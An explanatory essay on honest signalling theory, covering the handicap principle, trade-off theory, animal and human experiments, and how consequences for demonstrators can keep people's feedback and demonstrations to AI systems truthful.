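A charge on the signal alone can sometimes make signalling honest. Suppose signalling costs 1 for animals with the quality and 8 for those without. Both groups will signal to win a response worth 10. A charge of 5 on every signal raises the costs to 6 and 13, so only the animals with the quality still signal. A charge of 10 would stop both groups from signalling. The charge therefore helps only within limits, and only because signalling already cost the two groups different amounts.

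### A cost that can take any value

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended this result to signals that vary continuously. They start with what the signaller would gain from each possible response, then work out how else its payoff must change for honesty to be its best choice.

For example, suppose a chick gains 10z − z² from z grams of food. It would most like 5 grams, but its parent does best to give it 4. The chick asks for an amount by begging more or less intensely. If begging adds −2(z − 4) + D to the chick's payoff, its total becomes

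10z − z² − 2(z − 4) + D

Asking for 4 grams gives the chick 24 + D, while asking for 3 or 5 gives it 23 + D, so the honest request is best whatever the value of D. Apart from the benefit of the food, begging honestly lowers the chick's payoff by 3 if D is −3, has no effect if D is zero, and raises it by 3 if D is 3.

Számadó and colleagues showed that this works for any benefit that changes smoothly. The slope of the added term has to cancel the signaller's incentive to request more than the receiver wants to give, and its curvature has to make the honest request a peak in the signaller's payoff. But D, the realised effect of honest signalling, can take any value and can differ between hidden states. In models like Grafen's, where survival and mating success multiply, D also affects the slope that honesty requires, but honest signals can still be free or even beneficial.

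Honest signals always had a cost in earlier models because of the further assumptions that a stronger signal always costs more and that the lowest-quality signallers send no signal and incur no cost. Every other signaller must then incur some cost. Both assumptions may be realistic for a particular species, but honesty does not require them.

Whether an honest signal counts as free also depends on where you start measuring its cost. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues point out in *Honest signalling made simple* that when costs rise smoothly, an honest signaller signals at least slightly more than would suit it if nobody were watching. The chick above, for example, would always save some effort by begging a little less, even when D is positive and begging is beneficial overall. This saving can be tiny if costs rise steeply just beyond the honest level, and zero if they jump suddenly. The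 two results are compatible because one measures the cost from zero and the other from the signaller's cheapest option.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, propose abandoning the language of handicaps and costly signals. Their alternative, signalling trade-off theory, holds that signals are honest when signallers in different conditions face different trade-offs. In Grafen's example, males trade survival for mates, and a strong male gives up a smaller share of his survival for the same increase in display. He chooses the balance that gives him the most offspring, so the theory treats his display as an efficient investment.

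The theory also covers deception. If everyone faces the same trade-off, everyone chooses the same signal, which then carries no information. An edible butterfly can copy the warning colours of a toxic species if the colours cost both species the same. An animal close to death can exaggerate because it has little future survival to lose. In an article from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Zachar sums up the approach as asking what faking a signal would cost a particular person, given what else they could have done.

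Defenders of costly signalling reply that the theory was always about the cost of faking. Biernaskie and colleagues wrote in 2014 that its fundamental aspect is "the potential cost of faking a dishonest signal". Fraser similarly would count a signal as costly if others punish animals that send it falsely, even when honest animals pay nothing. Chisausky and colleagues accept that the handicap principle is false as a universal law, but defend a narrower handicap hypothesis. It holds that some signals are honest because they cost less for animals with the quality being signalled, and that honest signallers pay substantial costs in those cases. They place honest signals on a scale from free to expensive, where a signal's position depends on the shape of the cost curve.

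Much of the remaining dispute is about wording. Both sides agree that honesty depends on whether a false signal would benefit the sender, and that honest signals can be either free or costly. Grafen's own mathematical condition describes how the balance of marginal cost and marginal benefit changes with the sender's quality, which is close to what Számadó, Zachar and Penn call a differential trade-off. Calling a theory built on that condition "costly" does not change its predictions.

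But Zahavi's claim that waste proves honesty and Grafen's claim that honest persuasion requires waste were both substantive, and both were wrong. The mistake also led biologists to spend years measuring how much energy animals use on their signals, which cannot show whether a false signal would have benefited the animal sending it. For that, they would need to know how much different animals would lose and gain by sending the signal.

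A narrower disagreement concerns efficiency. Some biologists, including Számadó in earlier work, have described honest signallers as getting more benefit relative to the cost of signalling. Chisausky and colleagues construct a counterexample in which begging costs a very hungry chick more than a less hungry one. At its honest level of begging, the very hungry chick gets a benefit only about 1.1 times its cost, while the less hungry chick gets 3.8 times. Signalling is still honest, because each chick would do worse by begging either more or less. This counts against any version of trade-off theory that requires animals that signal strongly to get a better overall return.

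Only empirical evidence can show which kind of honest signal is most common in nature. Számadó, Zachar and Penn say no clear evidence supports handicaps, while Chisausky and colleagues leave the question open.

### Signals of need

Unlike Grafen's males, the begging chicks differ from one another mainly in how much they would gain from a response. Suppose begging costs every chick 4, and a meal is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 2 to a well-fed one. The hungry chick gains 6 by begging and the well-fed chick would lose 2, so begging is honest even though it costs both the same.

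Charles Godfray built the most influential model of this kind in 1991. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* explains that chicks in his model can beg at any intensity, and that begging harder costs more whatever the chick's condition. Hungrier chicks beg harder because extra food does more for them. In Grafen's earlier account, begging signals quality instead. Parents want to feed the chicks that are growing best, and larger chicks can sustain the effort of begging more easily. The same call could therefore indicate a hungry chick or a thriving one, depending on what parents are looking for and which costs and benefits differ between chicks.

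In the example with two chicks, honest begging has to be costly. Begging must cost more than 2, or the well-fed chick would beg too, and the hungry chick bears the same cost. Zahavi's conclusion therefore holds when a signal costs everyone the same and even those who should stay silent would like the response. It stops holding if the cost can depend on the chick's condition. *One problem, too many solutions* (2019) showed that Godfray's model then has infinitely many honest equilibria, including some in which honest begging benefits some of the chicks.

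The biologist John Maynard Smith devised a simpler model of need, the Sir Philip Sidney game. It is named after the Elizabethan poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier while dying himself. One player has a resource that could save the other's life, and the other can signal that they need it. If the players are relatives, each has an evolutionary interest in the other's survival.

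For example, suppose the players are siblings, so each counts the other's survival as worth half of its own. Giving the resource away lowers the donor's chance of survival by 0.2. Receiving it raises a needy sibling's chance by 0.8 and a healthy one's by 0.3. The donor does best to help only the needy sibling, because half of 0.8 is more than 0.2 and half of 0.3 is less. But a healthy sibling would still benefit from the resource, because it would gain 0.3 and lose 0.1 (half of the donor's loss), a net gain of 0.2. An honest signal must therefore cost at least 0.2, a fifth of the needy sibling's total chance of survival.

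That cost can leave both players worse off than if nobody could signal. Suppose half of siblings are needy and the signal costs 0.2. Without signals, the donor would do best to give the resource away every time, since half the average benefit of 0.55 is more than 0.2. The table compares the outcomes, counting each player's own survival plus half of the other's.

| | Donor | Sibling who may need help |
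|---|---|---|
| Honest signalling | 1.275 | 1.2 |
| Always giving, with no signals | 1.3 | 1.4 |

According to Quanta Magazine (2013), Carl Bergstrom and colleagues found in 1997 that the cost needed to keep a signal honest could be so high that both sides would be better off if the signal had never evolved. In *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025), computer agents learned to play the Sir Philip Sidney game by trial and error. For some payoffs, most agents learned to hand over the resource without waiting for a signal.

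A preference resembles need more than quality, although this is an inference from the models, and the biologists do not discuss feedback to AI. A strong peacock can carry a long train more easily than a weak one, but wanting shorter answers does not make it easier to press the button for them. People differ instead in how much they would gain if the system changed. The low-income student in the Pell Grants example has far more at stake than richer students, so if giving feedback took some effort, she might bother when they did not.

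But the comparison with need is limited, because the chicks all want food and their begging only has to show how badly they want it. People want different things, and a flat cost, like the swimming coach's £20 charge, is the same for true and false reports. Paying it could show that someone cares about the result, but the two labellers who lied about their rankings might well have paid it too.

### Partly honest signals

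Signals can also be honest only some of the time. Grafen accepted that some animals would cheat if they could display at an unusually low cost for their quality, as long as there were too few cheats to make females ignore the display. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993) went further and concluded that signals would almost never be perfectly honest.

Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, studied what happens when lying costs something but not enough to prevent it. Signalling can settle into a hybrid equilibrium, in which high-quality animals always signal, low-quality animals sometimes do, and receivers respond only some of the time.

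*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a version in which males court females. A female gets a payoff of 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one, and 1 from refusing. Any male gains 1 by mating. Suppose a quarter of the males are high-quality, and signalling costs 0.1 for them and 0.4 for the others. Full honesty is impossible because signalling would then guarantee a mating, so a low-quality male would gain 1 at a cost of only 0.4.

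If a third of the low-quality males signal, those signallers make up a quarter of all males, the same share as the high-quality males, who all signal. A female who sees the signal then has an even chance of a good mate and does equally well by accepting or refusing. If she accepts 40% of the time, a low-quality male gains 0.4 on average by signalling, which exactly covers his cost. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. Seeing the signal raises the chance, from the female's point of view, that a male is high quality from a quarter to a half, and if he doesn't signal, she can infer that he is low quality.

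In this example, lying stops only when its cost exceeds 1, the full value of a mating. Below that point, raising the cost makes females more trusting but leaves the share of liars unchanged. If signalling cost low-quality males 0.8 instead of 0.4, a third of them would still signal, but females would accept 80% of signals instead of 40%. Females also gain nothing on average from the partly honest signal, because their average payoff is 1 whether they accept or refuse it, the same as if they ignored every male.

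Partly honest signalling may be easier to reach than full honesty. Quanta Magazine reports that it could evolve in Bergstrom and colleagues' simulated populations, whereas biologists had struggled to explain how a population would arrive at costly full honesty. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* simulated players adjusting their behaviour over time in Spence's education model. Full separation between the two kinds of applicant was unlikely to emerge, while partly informative mixtures played an important role. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory game in which people also developed partly informative signals.

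Honest signallers lose out in these mixtures because receivers cannot tell them from the liars. In the example with courting males, a high-quality male never lies, but females still turn him down 60% of the time. Raters who never exaggerate would similarly lose out if a developer gave less weight to all extreme ratings because some were probably false.

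## What have tests on animals and people found?

Biologists have been testing Zahavi's idea on animals for more than forty years. Most studies measured what a display costs the animal making it, but honesty depends on what a false display would cost. A few field experiments come close to measuring the cost of a false display. The clearest evidence comes from laboratory games in which the experimenters set the costs.

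### What a test has to measure

A biologist could give strong and weak males the same exaggerated ornament and count each male's surviving offspring. If the weak males leave fewer than they would have with their natural ornaments, that loss could explain why weak males don't grow large ornaments. If they leave more, something else must be keeping their signals honest. Számadó and Penn argue in *Why does costly signalling evolve?* (2015) that a test of Grafen's model must also show that the same signal costs low-quality animals more than high-quality ones.

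Finding that a signal is both costly and honest does not show that the cost keeps it honest. The cost may include losses that every animal suffers whether or not it signals, and those losses do nothing to keep the signal honest.

Energy is also a poor measure of cost. Számadó and colleagues point out that every trait takes energy to build and that an animal may make up for that energy by gaining mates or food. If food is plentiful, a strenuous display may not reduce the number of offspring an animal has. A quiet call uses almost no energy but can be fatal if it attracts a hawk.

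Comparing wild animals without changing their signals can also mislead. People with large houses tend to have expensive cars because rich people can afford more of everything, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car. In the same way, males with long tails may outlive other males even if a longer tail would shorten any one male's life. In Grafen's example, the stronger male displayed almost twice as much as the weaker one and was still more than twice as likely to survive.

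Zahavi's claim about waste is even harder to test. A cricket has to sing loudly enough for distant females to hear, so a biologist would need to separate the cost of being heard from any extra cost that only keeps the song honest. Számadó and Penn say that nobody has proposed a way to do this, and they suspect it may be impossible even in principle.

### The sparrow's bib

Male house sparrows have a black patch, called a bib, on the throat and chest. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) found little evidence that bib size is an honest signal of rank. Textbooks have long presented the bib as a badge of status. Males with larger bibs supposedly rank higher, so rivals can avoid a fight by comparing bibs. The finding matters here because one has to know whether a signal is honest before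 asking what keeps it honest.

A meta-analysis combined 13 published studies with six unpublished datasets, which contained roughly as many males as the published studies. The average association between bib size and rank was 0.20 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.40), on a scale that nearly matches an ordinary correlation at such low values. A correlation of 0.20 would account for only about 4% of the variation in rank. An earlier meta-analysis of nine small studies had found a medium-to-large effect.

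The average association was about 0.41 in the published data and −0.09 in the unpublished data. Published effects also shrank over the years, until the recent ones were indistinguishable from zero. A standard statistical check for publication bias did not detect a problem, which became apparent only because Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues had collected the unpublished data. Some of these datasets came from projects that had never examined the question, so researchers had not necessarily withheld disappointing results. The bib may still indicate rank in some populations.

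The evidence for other well-known signals is no stronger. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues cite a review of dozens of studies on blue tit plumage, in which the only robust conclusion was that females look different from males. Theorists may therefore have tried to explain the honesty of some signals that were never reliable.

### The peacock's train

The peacock's train, Zahavi's own example, turns out to be less of a burden than he supposed. Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, had peacocks walk on a treadmill and calculated their energy use from the gases they breathed. They tested ten males in May, when the train was 1.5 metres long, and nine of the same birds in November, when they had shed it and were starting to grow a new one. The birds used less energy with the full train. At 0.75 metres per second, they used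 about 16% less per kilogram of body weight, based on the fitted curves.

The train itself is unlikely to make walking easier. Thavarajah and colleagues suggest that seasonal changes, such as a rise in testosterone that builds muscle, may more than offset the load. Their comparison therefore shows how much energy a peacock uses to walk when its body has adapted to the breeding season, but it can't isolate the effect of the train.

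Graham Askew found in 2014 that a peacock's train did not impair take-off. He cautioned that it might still affect running or stability in flight, and that males spend about 3% of their daily energy growing it, according to the University of Leeds' *Peacock's train is not such a drag* (2014). The literature review in *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* found no evidence that a full train puts males at greater risk from predators. In one feral population, the adult males that predators caught tended to have relatively small trains.

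Those males may have been weaker to begin with. None of these studies gave weak males long trains to see how they fared. The studies are evidence against the idea that the train is a heavy burden for the males that grow one, but they leave open whether a long train would burden weaker males enough to stop them from growing it.

### Begging chicks

*Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* compared two spotless starling chicks from each of 29 nests, both given the same amount of food for two days. Researchers fed one chick as soon as it opened its beak and made its sibling keep begging. The chicks made to keep begging did so for an average of 97 seconds an hour, compared with 27 seconds for their siblings and 59 seconds in wild nests. The two groups did not differ significantly in any of 14 measures, including weight gain, a stress hormone and several markers of immune function.

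Earlier papers reported that begging weakened the immune response in five bird species. One of these papers, *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, studied southern shrikes. The starling researchers reply that many of the experiments stimulated the heavy beggars more often, which could have stressed those chicks. Most of the papers also did not state whether the person measuring the immune response knew which group each chick was in.

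Costs may also take time to appear. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* found that chicks that begged more used more energy over the whole experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in any single session. The starling experiment was short and had only 29 pairs, so it could have missed slow or small effects.

To find out whether cost keeps begging honest, researchers would need to know what happens to a well-fed chick that begs as if it were starving. Measuring the cost to hungry chicks, however precisely, wouldn't be enough. Well-fed chicks don't beg on their own, and the drugs that may make them beg also interfere with the immune system.

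### Costs that fall harder on weaker animals

Male widowbirds have extremely long tails. In an experiment published in 1982, Malte Andersson changed the length of males' tails and found that females preferred the longest ones. An artificially long tail is a false signal, so the experiment showed that a false signal could bring benefits. Számadó and colleagues take it as evidence that a long tail is a good investment and not a wasteful handicap. But extra mates alone cannot establish that without evidence of how the longer tails affected the males' survival and whether they did more harm to weaker males.

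Dinh and Patek's *Tradeoffs explain scaling, sex differences, and seasonal oscillations* describes a 1994 experiment on barn swallows that provided this kind of evidence. Female barn swallows prefer males with long tail feathers, but males whose tails the researchers had lengthened caught smaller, poorer insects and were more likely to die. Males with naturally long tails coped best with the extra length, while males with naturally short tails gained the most when the researchers shortened their tails further. The same added length therefore did more harm to males that naturally signalled less, as both Grafen's model and trade-off theory predict.

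Wolf spiders show a similar pattern. Males court by drumming, and females prefer those that drum at a high rate, but drumming is exhausting and sometimes fatal. Well-fed males drummed more than poorly fed males and were more likely to survive it. Dinh and Patek know of no other signals for which researchers have shown a fitness cost that depends on the signaller's condition.

Dinh and Patek studied snapping shrimp, which fight by closing an enlarged claw so fast that it creates an imploding bubble of vapour. Rivals also judge one another by claw size. Among 677 shrimp of one species, those with large claws for their body size had smaller abdomens, which shrimp use for swimming and probably for escaping predators. This trade-off was steeper for smaller males but not for smaller females. Females with large claws also laid fewer and smaller eggs. Males with large claws were more likely to have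 a mate.

The shrimp findings fit the theory but are weaker evidence than the swallow experiment. Dinh and Patek did not alter any claws or measure fitness, so they avoid the word "costs". A larger claw also strikes harder, so it is a weapon as well as a signal. They present their results as support for the handicap principle, but they tested whether trade-offs differ between animals, and critics of the principle also expect such differences.

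Animals can also punish each other for false signals. In *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, researchers altered the facial stripes of cooperative fish. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as the controls, and fish with lightened stripes 1.5 times as much. Dinh and Patek cite a similar experiment in which paper wasps in poor condition met with aggression after researchers gave them the facial markings of a formidable fighter. But Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues note that other researchers have repeatedly challenged the claim that these markings show status.

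### Blue jays

Experimenters who design the game can control costs far more precisely. Polnaszek and Stephens (2014), as described by Számadó and Penn, trained pairs of blue jays in neighbouring cages. A light showed one jay, the sender, which of two conditions held, and the sender then hopped onto one of two perches. The other jay, the receiver, could see the sender's choice but not the light, and earned food if its response matched the condition. The experimenters changed the cost of signalling by making the sender fly back and forth first.

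When both birds earned food for a correct response, senders were honest no matter how much they had to fly. In another treatment, senders wanted the same response whatever the light showed. They often sent false signals when signalling took little flying, and became more honest when it took more. Receivers also followed the signals more when the signals were reliable.

The extra flying was the same burden whether the signal was true or false. It could still promote honesty because, as with the two begging chicks, senders of true signals gained more from the response.

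Polnaszek and Stephens saw their results as support for the handicap principle. Számadó and Penn reply that honest jays had to fly extra only because the experimenters required it. If only false signals had required extra flying, the birds should have been just as honest and done no extra flying. Receivers also couldn't see the flights, although Zahavi thought that an animal proves its honesty by visibly bearing a handicap.

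### A game with 196 students

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Flóra Samu and Károly Takács tested this argument on 196 students recruited in Budapest in 2018 and early 2019. In each round, a computer made half of the students signallers and the rest receivers, and secretly labelled half of the signallers high-quality and half low-quality. Each signaller sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who then decided whether to hand over a resource.

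Every signaller who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. Receivers earned the same amount if they gave it to a high-quality signaller or refused it to a low-quality one, so low-quality signallers had a reason to deceive them. After each round, receivers learned the signaller's true quality. Each group played three of the nine versions of the game, for 20 rounds each. Students took home their earnings from one randomly chosen round, plus 1,000 forints for attending.

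The nine versions combined three realised costs with three trade-offs. The realised cost was what high-quality signallers paid to send the symbol meant for them, which the researchers called the high-intensity signal. They paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100 forints. The trade-off was how much more this signal cost than the other one. The table shows this extra cost and how much more money a signaller would end up with by sending the high-intensity signal if it won the prize and the other signal did not.

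| | Extra cost, low-quality | Extra cost, high-quality | Net gain, low-quality | Net gain, high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Same trade-off for both | 1,500 | 1,500 | −300 | −300 |
| Trade-off depends on quality | 1,500 | 200 | −300 | 1,000 |

The researchers also adjusted the price of the other signal, so that they could change the realised cost while keeping the trade-off the same. In one version, high-quality signallers received 100 forints for sending the high-intensity signal and 300 for sending the other. They gave up 200 forints by being honest, but were still paid for their signal.

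The handicap principle predicts honesty in the three versions where high-quality signallers paid 100 forints. Trade-off theory predicts it in the three versions where the trade-off depended on quality. Each row of the next table combines the results of three versions. Honesty is the percentage of signals that matched the signaller's type, trust is the percentage of receivers' decisions that followed the signal, and accuracy is the percentage of those decisions that were correct. Random choices would give about 50% for each.

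| | Honesty | Trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signallers received 100 | 59.4% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
| Honest signallers paid nothing | 57.0% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| Honest signallers paid 100 | 60.3% | 56.6% | 51.5% |
| No trade-off | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Same trade-off for both | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| Trade-off depended on quality | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |

The trade-off clearly affected all three measures, while realised cost had no statistically significant effect on any of them. Receivers did better than chance only when the trade-off depended on the signaller's quality. Honesty was highest when this trade-off was combined with a payment of 100 forints to honest high-quality signallers, the opposite of a handicap.

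In both of the last two rows, a false claim to be high-quality cost 1,500 forints more than the truth. An honest claim to be high-quality cost only 200 forints in the last row, but 1,500 in the row above, which was more than the prize was worth. Making false claims expensive therefore wasn't enough, because true claims also had to be worth their cost to honest signallers.

The experiment tested realised cost less thoroughly than it tested trade-offs. Realised cost varied by only 200 forints, a sixth of the prize, and a defender of Zahavi could object that 100 forints is too small to count as a handicap. The results show that honesty can emerge without a realised cost, but they are weaker evidence that a much larger cost would make no difference.

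Honesty was also far from complete, mainly because high-quality signallers did not always claim to be high-quality. By the last rounds with the favourable trade-off, more than 90% of low-quality signallers sent the right signal, but only about 65% of high-quality signallers did. Receivers gave the resource in response to about 80% of high-intensity signals, but refused it in response to only 64% of the others. Behaviour was still improving over the 20 rounds, so a longer game might have produced more honesty.

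Some students tried to communicate honestly even when they didn't benefit from it. When both types faced the same trade-off, high-quality signallers still chose the expensive signal more often than low-quality ones did. When there was no trade-off, groups developed their own conventions for what the symbols meant, but receivers still did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that students may have valued honest communication because they kept switching roles, or that some people prefer telling the truth.

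### From signalling games to feedback

If people who give feedback to AI systems respond to incentives as these students did, they should rate more honestly the worse off a lie would leave them compared with the truth, provided that honest ratings remain worth giving. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved training an AI. A longer rating form takes everyone the same extra effort, so the student experiment gives no reason to expect it to make ratings more honest.

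The blue jays suggest one exception. A cost that was the same for everyone reduced lying because the birds had more to gain from true signals than from false ones. In pooled feedback, people often have more to gain from false signals. The person who wanted a score of 8 for the medicine chatbot got closer to it by reporting 10, so a cost large enough to stop the exaggeration would have stopped an honest report first.

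Most of these tests also involved one signaller and one receiver, so they didn't pool signals from many people. A successful lie won a student the entire prize, whereas one false rating among thousands barely changes the result. The receivers learned after every round whether a signal had misled them and could become more suspicious, but a developer seldom learns which ratings were false. The fish could see a misleading stripe and punish it, but raters usually can't see one another's ratings, even though they lose when somebody else exaggerates. These experiments therefore cannot show how large the cost of lying must be when many people's reports are pooled, or whether one person's exaggeration would lead others to exaggerate in return.

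## When do costly demonstrations stay truthful?

People have less reason to give a false demonstration if they have to live with the result. For example, two flatmates might teach a cooking robot by each making a curry for their own dinner. Ana uses 2 chillies, and Ben would like 6. Ben could use 10 to push the robot towards hotter food, but he would then have to eat a curry hotter than he likes.

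Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied when such consequences are enough to keep people honest. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis in a December paper with the same main title. An assistance game is a model in which an AI works for a person without knowing at first what that person wants. The person gains nothing by misleading the AI, because they share the same reward. A multi-principal assistance game has several people with different wishes, and the AI tries to maximise the sum of their rewards.

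In the version studied most closely in both papers, people act first and keep whatever reward their actions bring. The robot watches, infers what each person likes and then acts for the group. Each person therefore chooses the demonstration that maximises

β × (reward from the demonstration) + (reward from the robot's later behaviour)

The consequence weight β measures how much the direct results of a demonstration matter to the demonstrator, relative to its effect on the robot. It is larger when people give many demonstrations and smaller when the robot acts many times afterwards. If β is zero, people care only about the outcome of training, and Gibbard's theorems apply in full.

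### How a demonstrator can exaggerate

A common way to learn from demonstrations is feature matching. The system describes each demonstration by its features, such as the number of chillies, and looks for a reward that would lead the robot to reproduce the average features of all the demonstrations. Honest curries from Ana and Ben would average 4 chillies. Ben can calculate the demonstration that would get him exactly what he wants:

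(number of people × his target) − (total from everyone else) = (2 × 6) − 2 = 10

The average of 2 and 10 is 6. This is the same exaggeration as in the medicine chatbot that adopted the mean report. In a more complicated task, the ideal false demonstration may be impossible, so the demonstrator has to find the closest possible one. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a computer can do this efficiently, so people can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to protect them.

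The experiment used a gridworld, a simulated board on which a person or robot moves from square to square. In the July version, the board had 5 by 6 squares and three features, A, B and C, and each walk lasted 40 steps. The second of two demonstrators liked A and B about equally and did not care about C. When the first demonstrator cared only about A, the second did best by walking honestly. When the first cared only about C, the two disagreed more, which made it worthwhile for the second to lie by taking a different route.

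In December, Fickinger and colleagues varied β while keeping the first demonstrator honest. Once β exceeded about 100, the second demonstrator had reason to be honest too, and the two people's total reward from the robot rose significantly.

The threshold depends on the board's features and their scale, so it doesn't mean that people must generally care 100 times as much about their own demonstration as about the robot. The calculation weighed the demonstrator's reward against the squared distance between the combined features and the features the demonstrator was aiming for, so missing the target by 10 units counted as a loss of 100.

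### A bound on the gain from lying

A simple argument gives a value of β that removes the incentive to lie under any training method. Suppose that each person makes one choice, the robot then makes one choice, and every option is worth a whole number of points from 0 to M. Someone who demonstrates an option they like less than their favourite loses at least 1 point directly, which counts as β. The lie can improve the robot's choice by at most M points, from the worst option to the best. The net gain is therefore at most

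M − β

If β is greater than M, this is negative, and nobody gains by lying. With rewards from 0 to 10, any β above 10 is enough. The developer can then maximise the sum of everyone's inferred rewards. Otherwise, a strategyproof method would have to let one random person decide or restrict the robot to two options.

The argument relies on a minimum gap between a person's favourite and the next best option. If rewards can take any value, β must exceed M divided by that gap. Someone who values two dishes at 1.00 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 is certain to be honest only if β is above 20.

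Longer tasks also need a larger β. Fickinger and colleagues state the condition as β > M for tasks of any length, where M is the largest reward from a single step, but their argument supports this only for a single choice. In a task with T steps, a person may lose as little as β by taking one false step, while the robot's behaviour could improve by up to M on every step. By the same reasoning, β must be above M × T. For example, suppose each step is worth 0 or 1, the task has ten steps and β is 2. A person who takes one false step loses 2, but would gain 10 if that step persuaded the robot to do all ten steps their way instead of none.

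People with more than one favourite can still be strategic, however large β is. Someone who likes curry and pasta equally and hates soup loses nothing by cooking curry or pasta. If one flatmate has cooked pasta and another has cooked soup, this person should cook pasta to keep soup from winning. If the flatmates have cooked curry and soup, they should cook curry for the same reason. The best demonstration depends on what others do, but it is truthful in both cases because it shows one of the person's favourites.

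### Three flatmates and three dishes

When β is too small for the guarantee, consequences can still reduce lying. Fickinger and colleagues calculated the reduction for a vote with three people and three options. In the flatmates example, each person cooks one dinner, and the robot then makes the dish that most of them cooked, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Ben likes curry best, then pasta, then soup. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be what these dishes are worth to him, in that order, scaled to add up to 1. If the other two flatmates cook the same dish, it wins whatever Ben does. If only one of them cooks curry, Ben can make curry win by cooking it too. He can gain from lying only when one flatmate cooks pasta and the other cooks soup.

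In that case, cooking curry creates a three-way tie. The robot's dish is then worth a third of u₁ + u₂ + u₃ to Ben on average, which is 1/3, and he also enjoys his own curry. If he cooks pasta instead, pasta wins, and he eats it twice. Lying therefore pays if

(1 + β) × u₂ > β × u₁ + 1/3

The table shows Ben's total reward for different preferences and values of β.

| Value of curry, pasta and soup | β | Cooks curry (true) | Cooks pasta (false) |
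|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.9 |

In the first row, Ben's own dinner doesn't count, and he lies to avoid the risk of soup. In the second row, it counts as much as the robot's, and he is honest. He lies again in the third row because he now likes pasta almost as much as curry.

The condition also shows how many possible preferences leave room for a profitable lie. Consider first the people who get nothing from their third choice, so that u₂ = 1 − u₁. Their favourite can be worth anything from 1/2 to 1, and lying can pay if it is worth less than (2/3 + β) / (1 + 2β). The share of this range in which lying can pay is

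1 / (3 × (1 + 2β))

The same share holds for people who get something from their third choice, because the boundary between honest and dishonest preferences is a straight line that starts at the point where all three options are worth 1/3. It is a third when β is 0 and a ninth when β is 1, as Fickinger and colleagues found. It falls to about 1.6% when β is 10 but never reaches zero. (The July paper instead gives a ninth as the share of preferences that demonstrating protects but announcing does not. By this calculation, that share is two ninths.)

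Only people who are nearly indifferent between their top two options still have reason to lie. For them, the gap between the two can't exceed 0.11 when β is 1, or 0.016 when β is 10. Their lies distort the picture of their preferences only slightly, because they like the dish they pretend is their favourite almost as much as the real one.

These shares are calculated as if every combination of values were equally likely. A group in which most people have two close favourites would contain more potential liars. But a potential liar also needs the right opportunity. If each dish is equally likely to be each flatmate's favourite, the other two cook Ben's second and third choices only two times in nine.

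### Why an honest demonstration can be free

Fickinger and colleagues compare their result with economic models of lying, including models in which a system can detect claims too far from the truth. They do not discuss animal signals, but a link is easy to infer. The hidden state is which dish a person prefers, and the signal is the dish that person cooks.

Suppose curry is worth 0.6 to Ben and pasta 0.3, while Ana values them the other way round. Ben loses 0.3 by cooking pasta instead of curry, and Ana gains 0.3. The same signal therefore hurts someone who would be lying and benefits someone who is telling the truth. This is the simplest form of a differential trade-off, and the realised cost of honesty is zero because Ana cooks what she would have cooked anyway.

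Raising β is also safer than raising the charge on signals, which can deter honest signallers too, as it did in the experiment with students. With a larger β, people lose more by giving a false demonstration and gain more by giving a true one, so the change can't drive away people who are already doing what they like best.

### One dinner against a thousand

The difficulty is that β is usually small for a system that people will use many times. Suppose a false demonstration costs someone 0.5, and a successful one would improve each of 1,000 later uses by 0.3. Success is then worth 300 in total. Lying pays if the chance that it tips the outcome is greater than

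0.5 / 300 = 1/600

In this example, each later use matters as much as the demonstration, so β is only 0.001. For the three flatmates, the share of preferences under which someone could gain by lying would be 33.3%, almost the same as when demonstrations have no consequences.

People have less to gain from lying when they must give more demonstrations. In the July paper, the robot can count the dish each person cooks most often as their vote. To vote falsely, a person has to cook something other than their favourite on about half of the evenings. If their favourite is worth 0.6 to them and the next best dish 0.5, they lose 0.1 each time. Lying about one robot dinner can gain them at most 0.6, so 12 evenings of cooking are enough to remove the incentive to lie. But if the robot will make 1,000 dinners, removing it takes 12,000 evenings, or about 33 years.

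This guarantee covers the worst case, in which the liar is sure to succeed and the result changes from worthless to ideal, so fewer evenings would often be enough. But the robot isn't serving the group on evenings when people cook for themselves, so a developer who relies on consequences to keep people honest has to delay some of the system's benefit.

### Large pools

One person has less influence in a larger pool, so lying stops being worthwhile once the pool is big enough. How big depends heavily on what the would-be liar believes about everyone else. Suppose only pasta and soup have a realistic chance of winning, and a curry lover who prefers pasta to soup considers switching to pasta. The table shows how many other people it would take to reduce the curry lover's chance of changing the result to 1 in 600.

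| What the curry lover believes about the others | Number of others above which lying stops paying |
|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to choose pasta or soup | about 57,000 |
| Each has a 55% chance of choosing the more popular dish | about 480 |
| Any split between the two dishes is equally likely | about 300 |

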